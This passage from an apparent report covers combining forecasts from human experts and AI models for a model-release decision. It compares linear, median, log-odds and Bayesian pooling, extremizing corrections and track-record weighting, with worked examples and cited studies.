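An expert who consults a model and moves toward its answer may end up with a better estimate. But that estimate partly reflects the model's answer, even though it looks to the developer like an independent human opinion.

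Showing experts an AI model's answer can have a large effect on a panel. Three experts and an AI model might each have a typical error of 20 percentage points, with no errors in common. They could all answer separately, or each expert could see the AI's answer and move halfway toward it.

| Estimate | Typical error, answering separately | Typical error, after experts see the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
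| One expert | 20.0 points | 14.1 points |
| Average of three experts | 11.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Average of three experts and the AI | 10.0 points | 13.2 points |

Each expert's estimate improves when it moves toward the AI's answer, but the full panel's average gets worse. The AI's answer now makes up five eighths of that average instead of one quarter, so the AI's mistakes count for much more. The average of the experts alone is no better than before, because they now share the AI's mistake, which cancels out the benefit of its information.

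This kind of dependence is probably common among good forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. In FutureEval, Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, which prevented the bots from copying them but would not stop a Pro from using a model.

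Spiro looked for such influence in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move toward AI models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but it might have done so without AI influence, since people and models both respond to evidence about what will happen. Spiro therefore estimated jointly how far the crowd moved toward the eventual outcome and how far it moved toward the models' answer.

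Once the outcome is accounted for, the crowd moved an estimated 2.3% of the way toward the models' answer, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the models' answer was 40 points above the crowd's, that would be a shift of less than 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to about 3 points. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and Spiro calculates that a proper test would need about 500 questions.

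The timing is a more serious limitation. The models' answers date from 2025, and nobody could have consulted those models in February 2023, when ChatGPT was only two months old. The result is therefore weak evidence about experts who use much better models every day.

In another study, Spiro tested whether the crowd's errors had come to resemble those of the models by comparing their average errors on each of five topics. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the models' average errors and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.87 across topics. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, though one would expect it to have risen if people had been absorbing the models' biases.

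But five topics are too few to support a firm conclusion in either direction. The earlier correlation falls to 0.55 when technology is excluded, a topic on which the models' and the crowd's estimates were both 25 points too high on average. The later figures rest on only 60 questions, including eight on technology and six on health, and the change between the periods was not statistically significant. The technology result still gives safety developers a reason for caution. If people and models overestimated the same kinds of technological change before people had any models to consult, having them forecast separately would not be enough to make their errors cancel.

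*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) tested the influence of AI more directly, although with models that are now obsolete. In the study, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model. Those who had one of two GPT-4 assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that did not give forecasts. The researchers told one of the GPT-4 assistants to be overconfident and neglect base rates, yet it also helped, so some of the benefit may have come from discussing the question rather than from adopting the assistant's number. The study found no consistent evidence that the assistants made people's forecasts more alike and so weakened the crowd's average, but with only six questions it could easily have missed a moderate rise in shared errors.

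*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Schoenegger and colleagues, reported a second experiment from the same year with the roles reversed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 first made their own forecasts, then saw the median forecast of a human crowd and revised them. The revised forecasts were 17% to 28% more accurate, but averages of each model's first forecast and the human median were even more accurate.

The likely reason is that an average gives each side the same weight on every question, while a model that revises its own forecast chooses a new weight each time. These changes in weight only add noise unless the model moves furthest on the questions where it was most wrong. Alur and colleagues found a similar problem when combining forecasts from several AI agents. A model that read all the forecasts and produced a final one gave outliers too much weight and did substantially worse than a plain average.

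### Recording estimates before exposure

Researchers should record each expert's and each model's estimate before showing them anyone else's. Models can also find other people's estimates through search, so Alur and colleagues blocked their system from visiting the largest prediction markets, except in tests where they supplied the market price themselves.

However, seeing the AI's answer makes individuals more accurate, as the 2024 experiments found, and in some cases it also improves the panel. If the AI's typical error in the earlier example were 10 points instead of 20, and all four sources answered separately, the plain average would have a typical error of 9.0 points. If the experts first moved halfway toward the AI's answer, that error would fall to 7.6 points, because the more accurate source would have more influence.

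But the developer can reach the same 7.6 points by keeping the original estimates and giving the AI more weight. With the separate estimates, the developer can reproduce any result the experts would reach by moving toward the AI's number. Recovering the original estimates from the revised ones requires knowing how far each expert moved. Recording the experts' estimates before they see the AI's number therefore loses nothing, as long as seeing it only changes the weight on each number. It also lets the developer correct the weights later if the AI turns out to be worse than expected.

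Seeing the model's answer can do more than that when it includes a fact or an argument. A virologist might learn from the answer that a newer model no longer makes a certain laboratory mistake, and might see consequences that the answering model had missed. Averaging their first estimates would leave out that insight, so the developer should ask the virologist for a second estimate after the exchange and keep both. If the decision depends on one expert, the revised estimate is usually better. For a panel, it is safer to average the first estimates, and the developer should ask any expert who makes a large revision what new information caused it.

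Experts and models may correct each other better if they exchange evidence before probabilities. Alur and colleagues improved their supervisor agent by telling it to find where the forecasts disagreed and search for facts that could settle the disagreements. A developer could similarly ask experts for an estimate, show them the model's sources and reasoning, ask for a revised estimate, and only then reveal the model's probability. The first revision would reflect the evidence, and any further revision would show how much the model's probability alone had influenced the experts.

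This procedure can't remove what experts have already absorbed from models in their daily work. If an expert read an AI-written summary of the laboratory trials beforehand, its mistakes affect both the first estimate and the second.

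## Which formula should turn several probabilities into one?

A developer who has recorded every estimate separately still needs a single probability for the release decision. Each formula for combining the estimates assumes something about how much the sources' evidence overlaps. Given the same estimates, two reasonable formulas can produce probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

### Four common rules

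The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that sum to 1.

The linear pool is exactly right when one source has the correct probability, the others add nothing, and the developer can't tell which is which. Suppose two AI models rely on rival accounts of how novices learn laboratory work. One gives 2%, the other gives 30%, and the developer thinks each account is equally likely to be correct. The probability is then their average, 16%. The two models' evidence isn't cumulative here, because at most one of them is informative. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the linear pool partly on this ground.

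The median is the middle estimate, or the average of the middle two. It is most useful when most panel members are sound but a few may be wildly wrong, since one extreme answer can hardly move it. It works best if errors fall above and below the best estimate equally often and the members don't err together. But a well-informed minority also has little effect on it. In the earlier panel of one informed virologist and four people who knew nothing, the median is 10% and the right answer is 50%.

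The log-odds pool averages the log-odds and turns the result back into a probability. With equal weights, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n).

Estimates of 10% and 50% have odds of 1/9 and 1. The log-odds pool takes the square root of their product, which gives odds of 1/3, or a probability of 25%, while the linear pool gives 30%. The log-odds pool works best when the sources have the same evidence and misjudge its strength by random factors. If the right answer is 1% and two sources misjudge the odds tenfold in opposite directions, their estimates are 0.1% and 9.2%. The log-odds pool then gives 1%, while the linear pool gives 4.6%.

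The log-odds pool is the wrong formula for calibrated sources whose judgments are conditionally independent, although Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, writes that researchers have recommended it for them. For the three AI models whose separate evidence justified 98.8%, it gives 50%.

Bayesian multiplication, the calculation behind the 98.8%, handles that case. On the log-odds scale, it adds each source's evidence L to the shared prior:

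combined log-odds = prior log-odds + L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ, where L = log-odds of the estimate − prior log-odds.

This rule is exact for calibrated sources with separate evidence, such as experts who have each run a different experiment.

### A rule for partly shared evidence

Most panels need a formula between multiplying the evidence and averaging it. We can derive one by assuming that the sources are calibrated and equally informative. We also assume that, whether the new model is dangerous or harmless, each source's evidence L is normally distributed with variance v, and any two sources' evidence has correlation r.

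Calibration determines the average size of L. Suppose L is normally distributed with variance v, and its mean is m for dangerous models and −m for harmless ones. A given value of L is then more likely for a dangerous model than for a harmless one by a factor of e^(2mL/v). If the source is calibrated, the logarithm of that factor is L itself, so 2m/v = 1 and m = v/2.

Next, add up the evidence of all n sources and call the sum S. Since the sources are interchangeable, S contains everything the developer needs from them. It averages nv/2 for dangerous models and −nv/2 for harmless ones. Its variance is nv[1 + (n − 1)r], by the same steps that gave the variance of an average earlier. Putting these into the expression for the logarithm gives

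2 × (nv/2) × S / (nv[1 + (n − 1)r]) = S / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The combined estimate is therefore

combined log-odds = prior log-odds + (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / [1 + (n − 1)r].

If r is 0, this is Bayesian multiplication. If r is 1, the divisor is n, and the formula becomes the log-odds pool.

In the example of the three AI models, each answer of 50% multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9, so each L is ln 9, or 2.20, and the sum is 6.59. If r is 0.6, the divisor is 2.2 and the combined evidence is 3.00, which multiplies the prior odds by 20 to give 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. The result would be 98.8% if the models had separate evidence, and 50% if they all relied on a single shared report. An r of 0.2 would give 92%. With r at 0.6, even a thousand models that all answered 50% would not raise the result above 81%.

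Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, derive weights of the same form. Each of k interchangeable experts gets a weight of 1/[(k − 1)ρ + 1], and the prior gets 1 − k/[(k − 1)ρ + 1]. With three experts and a ρ of 0.6, each expert's weight is 0.45 and the prior's is −0.36. The negative weight corrects for counting the prior more than once. Their formula uses a scale based on the normal distribution instead of log-odds. Their ρ is the correlation between the experts' information without conditioning on the true answer, so it includes agreement that comes from responding to the same facts, which r leaves out.

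The correlations of signed errors in the forecasting studies, such as Spiro's 0.77, are not estimates of r, and using them as r can make the combined probability badly wrong. In the imaginary set of 1,000 models, the sources are independent given the truth, so r is 0. Yet each source answers 50% when it raises an alarm and 1.2% when it doesn't, and the signed errors of any two sources have a correlation of 0.61. A developer who used 0.61 as r would combine three alarms into 68%, when the right answer is 98.8%. To estimate r, the developer should calculate the correlation between the sources' evidence L on past questions, separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

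Even with the right r, the formula can give the wrong answer, because it assumes normal distributions. Suppose the three sources in the imaginary set all copy a single alarm 60% of the time and work separately the other 40%. Each is as accurate as before, and r is 0.6. All three now raise the alarm for 83 of the 100 dangerous models and 54 of the 900 harmless ones, so a triple alarm means a 60% probability of danger, not 69%. The formula gives the correct answer for both kinds of source only when r is 0 or 1.

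### Why averages are too timid

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability further from the prior because the sources hold different evidence. The counts below, for two separate sources and the imaginary set of 1,000 models, show why this can be necessary.

| Alarms | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share dangerous | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81 | 9 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
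| One | 18 | 162 | 10% | 26% | 10% |
| Neither | 1 | 729 | 0.14% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Each source is perfectly calibrated, but their average is not. It is much too low when both raise an alarm and about nine times too high when neither does. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not extreme enough overall. In this example, the log-odds pool is right when the sources disagree, because their evidence cancels, but it is just as underconfident as the linear pool when they agree.

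Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons why combined forecasts are too close to 50%. The first is random error near the ends of the scale. An estimate that should be 99% can be too high by at most 1 point but too low by up to 99, so errors pull the average toward 50%. This affects the linear pool but not the median. The second is that sensible forecasters keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they lack some of the evidence. If each lacks a different part, the group's combined evidence justifies more confidence than any member has, so the median and the log-odds pool need extremizing too.

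The correction that Baron and colleagues use is

pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

which multiplies the log-odds by a. They fitted a to 80 yes-or-no questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. For people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the best value was 2.43 for the mean forecast and 1.78 for the median. For the others it was 3.08 and 2.34. Extremizing cut the Brier score of the non-experts' mean forecast from 0.196 to 0.139, which was better than the experts' 0.148 after the same treatment. Baron and colleagues chose a and measured the gain on the same questions, though leaving out one question at a time hardly changed the best value. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a similar correction with a single adjustable number, using forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

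### How far to extremize

The formula for partly shared evidence gives the right amount directly. Rewriting the sum of the evidence as n times its average gives

combined log-odds = prior log-odds + {n / [1 + (n − 1)r]} × average evidence.

The log-odds pool counts the average evidence once. The right multiplier for that average is n/[1 + (n − 1)r], the same formula as for the effective number of sources, except that r is now measured given the truth. For three sources with an r of 0.6, the multiplier is 1.36.

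*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* reaches a similar result by treating evidence as many small pieces, with each forecaster seeing some of them. Its typical multiplier is N/[1 + (N − 1)λ] times a term that grows with the group's total information, where λ is the share of one forecaster's information that another also has. According to the paper, the right multiplier should rise with the number and diversity of the forecasters and fall when they collaborate or share resources. It also varies from question to question and can be below 1, so a multiplier slightly above 1 will sometimes hurt, though it is more likely to help.

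*Modeling Probability Forecasts* predicts that forecasts from more expert panels need more extremizing, because those panels hold more information in total, but the experts' forecasts in Baron and colleagues' data needed less. Both could be true in different panels, since extra knowledge reduces the need for extremizing if all the experts share it and increases the need if only one of them has it.

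A multiplier fitted to human crowds may therefore be far too large for a group of similar AI models. Suppose three models, built by one developer from the same training data, start from a prior of 50% and each answer 80%. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.5, a typical value for people, gives 97%. If the correlation r between their evidence is 0.9, the right multiplier is only 1.07, which gives 82% and leaves an 18% chance of being wrong instead of 3%.

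A multiplier fitted to human forecasts also corrects for human underconfidence, and a given model may be more or less underconfident than people are. It is safer to correct each model's calibration first, using its own past forecasts, and then extremize only for evidence that the sources hold separately. Otherwise one multiplier has to account for both underconfidence and separate evidence, and it becomes wrong as soon as the developer adds another model from the same family.

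### Away from what?

Most published corrections push a forecast away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction for rare events. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast because it is further from the usual rate, even though it is closer to 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) likewise push forecasts of quantities away from the average outcome.

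Suppose the shared prior for a catastrophe is 1%, and two sources each answer 10%, so each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. The right combined estimate is 55% if their evidence is independent and 10% if they found the same evidence. A developer who borrowed the correction with a = 2.5 from geopolitical forecasting would get 0.4%, which is below the prior even though both sources found evidence of danger.

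### When to move toward the middle

Sometimes the pooled estimate should be less extreme than the average. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example in which two experts estimate the probability that a future borrower will default. At first, both consider every default rate equally likely, so their prior is 50%. Each then sees the records of two past loans, one of which they both see. One expert sees two defaults and answers 75%. The other sees one default and one repayment and answers 50%.

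The average of their answers is 62.5%. The loan that both experts saw must be a default, since the first expert saw only defaults. Together they have seen three loans, two of which ended in default, so the right estimate is 60%. The average is slightly too high because it counts the shared default twice. If the experts had seen four different loans with three defaults, the right estimate would have been 67%, and the developer should have extremized. So for the same two answers, the right estimate can be above or below the average, depending on whether the experts share one loan record.

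Overconfident sources are another reason to be cautious about extremizing. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that the linear pool becomes less confident as its members disagree more. This is a fault if each member is calibrated, but it can improve calibration if the members are overconfident. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme. AI models that give probabilities of 1% or 99% too often would also need a value of a below 1.

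Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on machine-learning models instead of people. They combined three models' predictions for about a million home loans and 73,000 used cars, and their method predicted defaults and defective cars more accurately than existing methods. With so many outcomes, they could fit the weights to the data. A developer with only a few outcomes has to estimate r much more roughly or work without it.

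### Three siblings and an expert

The choice of rule matters most for small probabilities. Suppose three sibling models each give a 0.1% estimate for the chance of a catastrophe, and an expert's estimate is 10%. The table shows each rule's result with the siblings counted as three separate sources and as one. The last row assumes a shared prior of 1%.

| Rule | Siblings counted separately | Siblings counted once |
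|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Linear pool | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.32% | 1.0% |
| Bayesian multiplication | 0.011% | 1.1% |

For the log-odds pool, each sibling's log-odds are −6.91 and the expert's are −2.20. The average of all four values is −5.73, or 0.32%. The average of one sibling's value and the expert's is −4.55, or 1.0%.

Counting the three siblings as one estimate doubles the linear pool's result, triples the log-odds pool's and multiplies the Bayesian one by about a hundred. The rules that respond most to evidence therefore produce the largest errors when the developer miscounts it. The median has a different weakness. Because the three siblings form a majority, it always falls within the range of their estimates, however far away the expert's is.

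The difference can change the decision. Suppose the developer would delay the release for any probability above 1%. Using the linear pool, it would delay whether the siblings count as three sources or one. Using the log-odds pool, it would release if they count as three and delay if they count as one, though the probability would then be barely above 1%. Counting them as exactly one source may also overcorrect for their correlation. If their evidence has an r of 0.6 given the truth and is independent of the expert's, the developer can divide the siblings' total evidence by 2.2 before adding the expert's. With the prior of 1%, this gives 0.47%.

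### Linear or log-odds pooling for rare catastrophes?

Even after the developer has counted the siblings once, the linear pool gives a probability five times as high as the log-odds pool does. Forecasters have argued for years about which is better, and much of the argument depends on why the sources disagree.

If 0.1% and 10% are rough readings of the same evidence, one too low and the other too high, the log-odds pool's 1.0% is a sensible estimate. If only one source has understood the problem, and each is equally likely to be the one, the probability is 5.05%, as in the linear pool. Supporters of the linear pool add that expected harm is proportional to probability. According to the essay, the decision should depend mostly on the chance that the expert has good reason for the higher figure. The linear pool meets this condition, since the siblings contribute only 0.05 percentage points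 of the 5.05%.

A reader of the essay objects with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The linear pool gives 1%, which would make the ticket well worth buying, while the log-odds pool gives about one in 20 million. Another reader answers with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them look at the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up in a database, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The ten estimates are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both.

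The two sides also disagree about whether an estimate near zero implies strong evidence. Supporters of log-odds pooling argue that someone who says one in a billion presumably has a strong reason, yet if the other expert says 10%, replacing 0.1% with one in a billion moves the linear pool only from 5.05% to 5.00%. According to the essay, a number near zero need not come from strong evidence. An expert can give a particular sequence of 20 coin tosses a probability of one in a million just by believing the coin is fair, but an expert who gives it 10% must know something remarkable. Likewise, if the kind of catastrophe in question is very rare, the expert who says 10% is making the more surprising claim.

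But the essay goes too far in saying that averaging log-odds is never correct. One reader simulated experts who watch the same evidence unfold and stop at different times without knowing who stopped last. Those who watched longest tend to have the most extreme estimates, and the log-odds pool beat the linear pool across a wide range of settings. The essay's author eventually accepted that the simulated experts were calibrated. However, the simulation starts from 50%, so it doesn't show that the most extreme estimate deserves extra weight when the starting point is already close to zero.

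A stronger argument for the linear pool is that some sources are unreliable. If the sibling models answered one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the log-odds pool would fall from 1.0% to 0.001%, and a language model can give such an answer without any new evidence. The linear pool limits the damage because the average of two equally weighted estimates is never less than half the higher one. But the same limit lets one alarmist keep the pooled estimate high, however much good evidence there is for a lower one.

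Each pooling method also violates a rule of probability that the other satisfies. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The log-odds pool gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the linear pool gives each a third. Readers suggest rescaling the results to add up to 100%, but the essay's author replies that the probability of one event would then depend on whether the developer had also asked about the others.

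If its weights stay fixed, the linear pool can give different answers depending on whether the developer pools before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that a test result multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 10. If the sources update first, they answer 1.0% and 53%, which average to 27%. If the developer pools first and then updates, the answer is 35%. The log-odds pool gives the same answer in either order. The linear pool does too if the developer also updates the weights. The expert had given catastrophe a higher probability and so had more reason to expect the test result, which justifies raising the expert's weight from 50% to 65%. With the new weights, updating first also gives 35%.

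Track records don't settle the matter for rare events. A participant in the essay's discussion reports that the log-odds pool and the median consistently beat the linear pool on single yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For AI forecasters the contest is closer. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined 1,121 pairs of models on ForecastBench questions and checked whether each pair could match a stronger model. With equal weights, 6.2% of pairs did so under the linear pool and 4.6% under the log-odds pool. But 33% came within 5% of the stronger model's Brier score under the log-odds pool, compared with 31% under the linear pool. (Weights learned from past questions favoured the linear pool much more clearly.)

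The Brier score also barely distinguishes 1.0% from 5.1%. If 1.0% is the right probability, a forecaster who always says 5.1% scores only 0.0016 worse on average. To reject 5.1% with 95% confidence, the developer would need 58 separate questions of the same kind on which the catastrophe never happened. A logarithmic score like FutureEval's is more sensitive to small probabilities, but it can't make up for a lack of comparable cases.

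Asking the sources what prior they started from is often more useful. If they all accept a prior of 0.1%, the siblings' estimate of 0.1% reflects no new evidence and the expert's 10% reflects strong evidence of danger, so the answer is 10%. If they all accept a prior of 10%, the expert's estimate reflects no new evidence and the siblings' reflects strong evidence of safety, so the answer is 0.1%. So if the sources are calibrated, either extreme can be right, and neither pool would produce it.

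When the sources can't agree on a prior, the developer can ask why their estimates differ. If the expert and the models cite the same evidence but judge its strength differently, the log-odds pool is better. If they rely on incompatible accounts of what would happen, and the developer can't tell which is correct, the linear pool is better, weighted by how plausible each account is.

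## How should sources be chosen and weighted when there is a track record?

If the sources have answered earlier questions whose outcomes are now known, the developer can use their past errors to set the weights of a linear pool. The formula is simple and dates from the 1960s, but it needs many past questions, and an AI model's record on old questions can be misleading.

### The best weights for two sources

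Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and used the past errors of each set to choose its weight. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

Take two sources with no average bias, whose errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r. If source 1 gets a weight of w and source 2 gets 1 − w, the error variance of the combined estimate is

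w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂.

This is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

2ws₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂² + 2(1 − 2w)rs₁s₂ = 0.

Solving for w gives the same formula as for the AIA Forecaster and the market price, written here with standard deviations and a correlation:

w = (s₂² − rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂).

Let source 1 be the worse one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 against 1 for source 2. If their errors are unrelated, source 1 deserves a weight of 31%. At a correlation of 0.5 it deserves 14%, at 0.67 nothing, and at 0.8

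w = (1 − 1.2) / (2.25 + 1 − 2.4) = −0.24.

The worse source's weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds s₂/s₁, the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger.

The developer should then move the combined estimate away from the worse source's answer, as in Byun and Wilder's model. At a correlation of 0.8, when the better source is 10 points too high, the worse one is on average 12 points too high (0.8 × 1.5 × 10). If the better source says 30% and the worse one says 40%, the combined estimate is 27.6%. The benefit is small, since the error variance falls only from 1 to 0.95.

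Chance in the outcomes inflates measured error correlations but does not bias these weights. It adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance rs₁s₂, and that amount cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. The developer can therefore calculate the weights from forecasts and outcomes, without a benchmark for the best attainable probability. But chance makes the weights harder to estimate.

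### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The formula requires the true variances and correlation, and the developer has only estimates. When the errors are normally distributed, fitting weights for k sources to n past questions multiplies the expected squared error on new questions by about

1 + (k − 1)/(n − k),

compared with using the ideal weights. Equal weights have no such cost, because there is nothing to estimate.

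For example, suppose two sources' own mistakes have variances of 0.036 and 0.030 (typical errors of 19 and 17 percentage points) and a covariance of 0.024. The ideal weights are one third and two thirds, which give an error variance of 0.0280, compared with 0.0285 for equal weights. Weights fitted to past questions need about 58 questions to match equal weights if chance plays no part, and about 258 if the questions are about single events and chance adds a variance of 0.10.

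Economists have long found that elaborate weights often do no better than a plain average, a finding they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes an explanation by Smith and Wallis, which is roughly that estimating weights can add more error than the ideal weights would remove, for example when those ideal weights are nearly equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that estimated weights are often further from the ideal ones than equal weights are. The review *Forecast combinations* notes that a plain average came third on yearly data in M4, a large forecasting competition.

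Negative weights are especially unreliable. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) found in *Too similar to combine?* that they arise when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, which is also when estimated weights vary most. If two sources' errors have standard deviations of 1.1 and 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the worse source's ideal weight is −0.38, but an estimate from 50 past questions will typically be off by about 0.4. The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues consider this better than keeping them but not optimal. Their own method beat equal weights by more than 10% on forecasts of European inflation.

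Another common remedy is to ignore the correlations and weight each source by the inverse of its mean squared error. According to *Forecast combinations*, early studies found that this worked better than estimating the correlations. But those studies combined statistical forecasts of economic and business data. For a panel of several similar AI models and a few experts, ignoring the correlations can be a serious mistake.

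### Six models and three experts

In a hypothetical panel, six AI models and three human experts are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1. The correlation between errors is 0.75 for any two models, 0.2 for any two experts, and 0.3 for any model and any expert.

By the formula for the variance of an average, the models' average has an error variance of 0.75 + 0.25/6 = 0.79, and the experts' average has 0.2 + 0.8/3 = 0.47. The covariance between the two averages is 0.3. Applying the Bates-Granger formula to the two averages gives the models a combined weight of

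(0.467 − 0.3) / (0.792 + 0.467 − 0.6) = 0.25.

| Method | Total weight on the models | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all nine | 67% | 0.54 |
| Experts alone | 0% | 0.47 |
| Mean of the two group averages | 50% | 0.46 |
| Best weighting | 25% | 0.42 |

The mean of all nine sources is the worst of these methods, and the developer would do better to discard the models than to use it. Weighting by accuracy would not help, because all nine sources are equally accurate and would get equal weights. The best weighting counts each expert about six times as much as each model. Adding a seventh model as good as the others would raise the variance of the overall mean to 0.55. The large bot teams in FutureEval also did worse than small ones, but they included weaker bots.

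Averaging within each group and then across the groups removes most of the problem without estimating any weights. Grouping also reduces the number of past questions needed to fit useful weights. With 50 past questions, fitting nine separate weights would give an expected variance of about 0.51, worse than the mean of the two group averages. Fitting only one weight, for the models as a group, would give 0.43. The developer would need about 94 past questions for nine separate weights to beat the mean of the group averages, but only about 13 for the single group weight to do so.

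Sources should be grouped by which ones err together. *Forecast combinations* describes a method that clusters forecasters by past accuracy, averages each cluster and then weights the clusters. However, this would put all nine sources here in one cluster. Grouping by company is also unreliable, since Kohli's most correlated graders were Claude and Gemini, which are made by different companies. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) proposes measuring how models differ in their written reasoning and using that to choose a smaller panel. This could help when few outcomes are known, but models that reason differently may still make the same mistakes.

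Grouping is risky when a group has only one source, because that source gets as much weight as all six models together. If the panel had one expert with an error variance of 3 instead of three experts, the mean of the two groups would have a variance of 1.21, compared with 0.77 for the mean of all seven sources. Before giving a lone source so much weight, the developer should check that it is reasonably accurate.

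### What learned weights have achieved

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test on AI forecasters. They sorted 70 forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group they looked for pairs of weaker models that together could match the strongest one. They fitted the weights on a random half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

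With learned linear weights, 28% of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6% with equal weights. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups. Larger teams added little, as teams of three succeeded in 12 groups and teams of four or five in 11.

The figure of 11 groups is too optimistic, because Peng and colleagues picked the best pair in each group by its score on the test questions. With about 70 pairs per group, some would have done well by luck. A developer must pick a pair before seeing the outcomes, so the 28% is a better guide to the chance of success. Even that may be too high for future questions, because the random split put both earlier and later questions in each half.

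Part of the gain may also come from recalibration. The learned weights did not have to sum to 1, so they could lower every forecast if the models tended to overestimate probabilities, which an ordinary average can't do. But Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating the individual models does not generally explain the improvement. The gains were largest on financial questions, where the strongest models had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%.

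Douven tested more flexible ways to combine forecasts from 15 models. One was a logistic regression, which gives each model's forecast a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability. The other was a small neural network, which can also learn more complicated combinations. Douven trained both on 160 older questions from the play-money market Manifold, then tested them on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

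The logistic regression had the best Brier score, at 0.241, compared with 0.264 for the neural network and 0.313 for the plain average. The neural network was slightly better at ranking true statements above false ones, so neither model was clearly superior, and the neural network's extra complexity seems to have helped little.

However, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The plain average was overconfident, so much of the improvement must come from pulling its forecasts toward the middle. Douven found a formula based on the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's that scored 0.243, although it can only give answers between 27% and 73%. The learned methods found some real information, because the logistic regression ranked a true statement above a false one 63% of the time, while the plain average did so half the time.

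Nine of the 15 models got negative weights in the logistic regression. Douven takes this as evidence that the method uses differences between the models' errors instead of picking the best models. The size of a model's weight tended to rise with the independence of its errors (a correlation of 0.48) and had almost no relation to its accuracy. But that correlation is not statistically significant with only 15 models, and some of the negative weights are probably noise, because so many of the models are similar and there were only 160 training questions.

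### Adding models to an existing forecast

A developer who already has a good human forecast may want to know only whether models can improve it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 questions, each with an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. Four open models forecast the same questions without seeing it. Their method, competence-gated pooling, has four steps:

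1. Fit weights for the outside forecast and the four models on all past questions. The weights sum to 1 but may be negative.
2. Fit another set of weights using only past questions from the same outside source.
3. Average the two sets. With n past questions from that source, its own weights count for n/(n + 50) and the general weights for the rest.
4. Adjust the combined forecast so that it matches the frequencies observed so far.

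The third step is a form of shrinkage, which limits the error from small samples. A source with 10 past questions gets mostly the general weights, while one with 500 gets mostly its own.

The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, much worse than the recalibrated outside forecasts at 0.0757. The combination scored 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement over the outside forecasts alone (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). As with the AIA Forecaster, the less accurate source still helped, but how much it helped depended on where the outside forecast came from.

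| Outside forecast | Questions | Brier score alone | With the models | Clear gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (real-money market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | No |
| Manifold (play-money market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | Yes |
| Crowds from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | Yes |
| INFER (forecasting crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | Yes |
| Statistical forecasts of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | Yes |

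The models' total weight averaged 20% on the questions with the fewest traders or forecasters and 3% on those with the most. A small panel of safety experts may be more like a thinly traded market than a busy one, in which case models would have more to add, but the study included no forecasts on safety questions.

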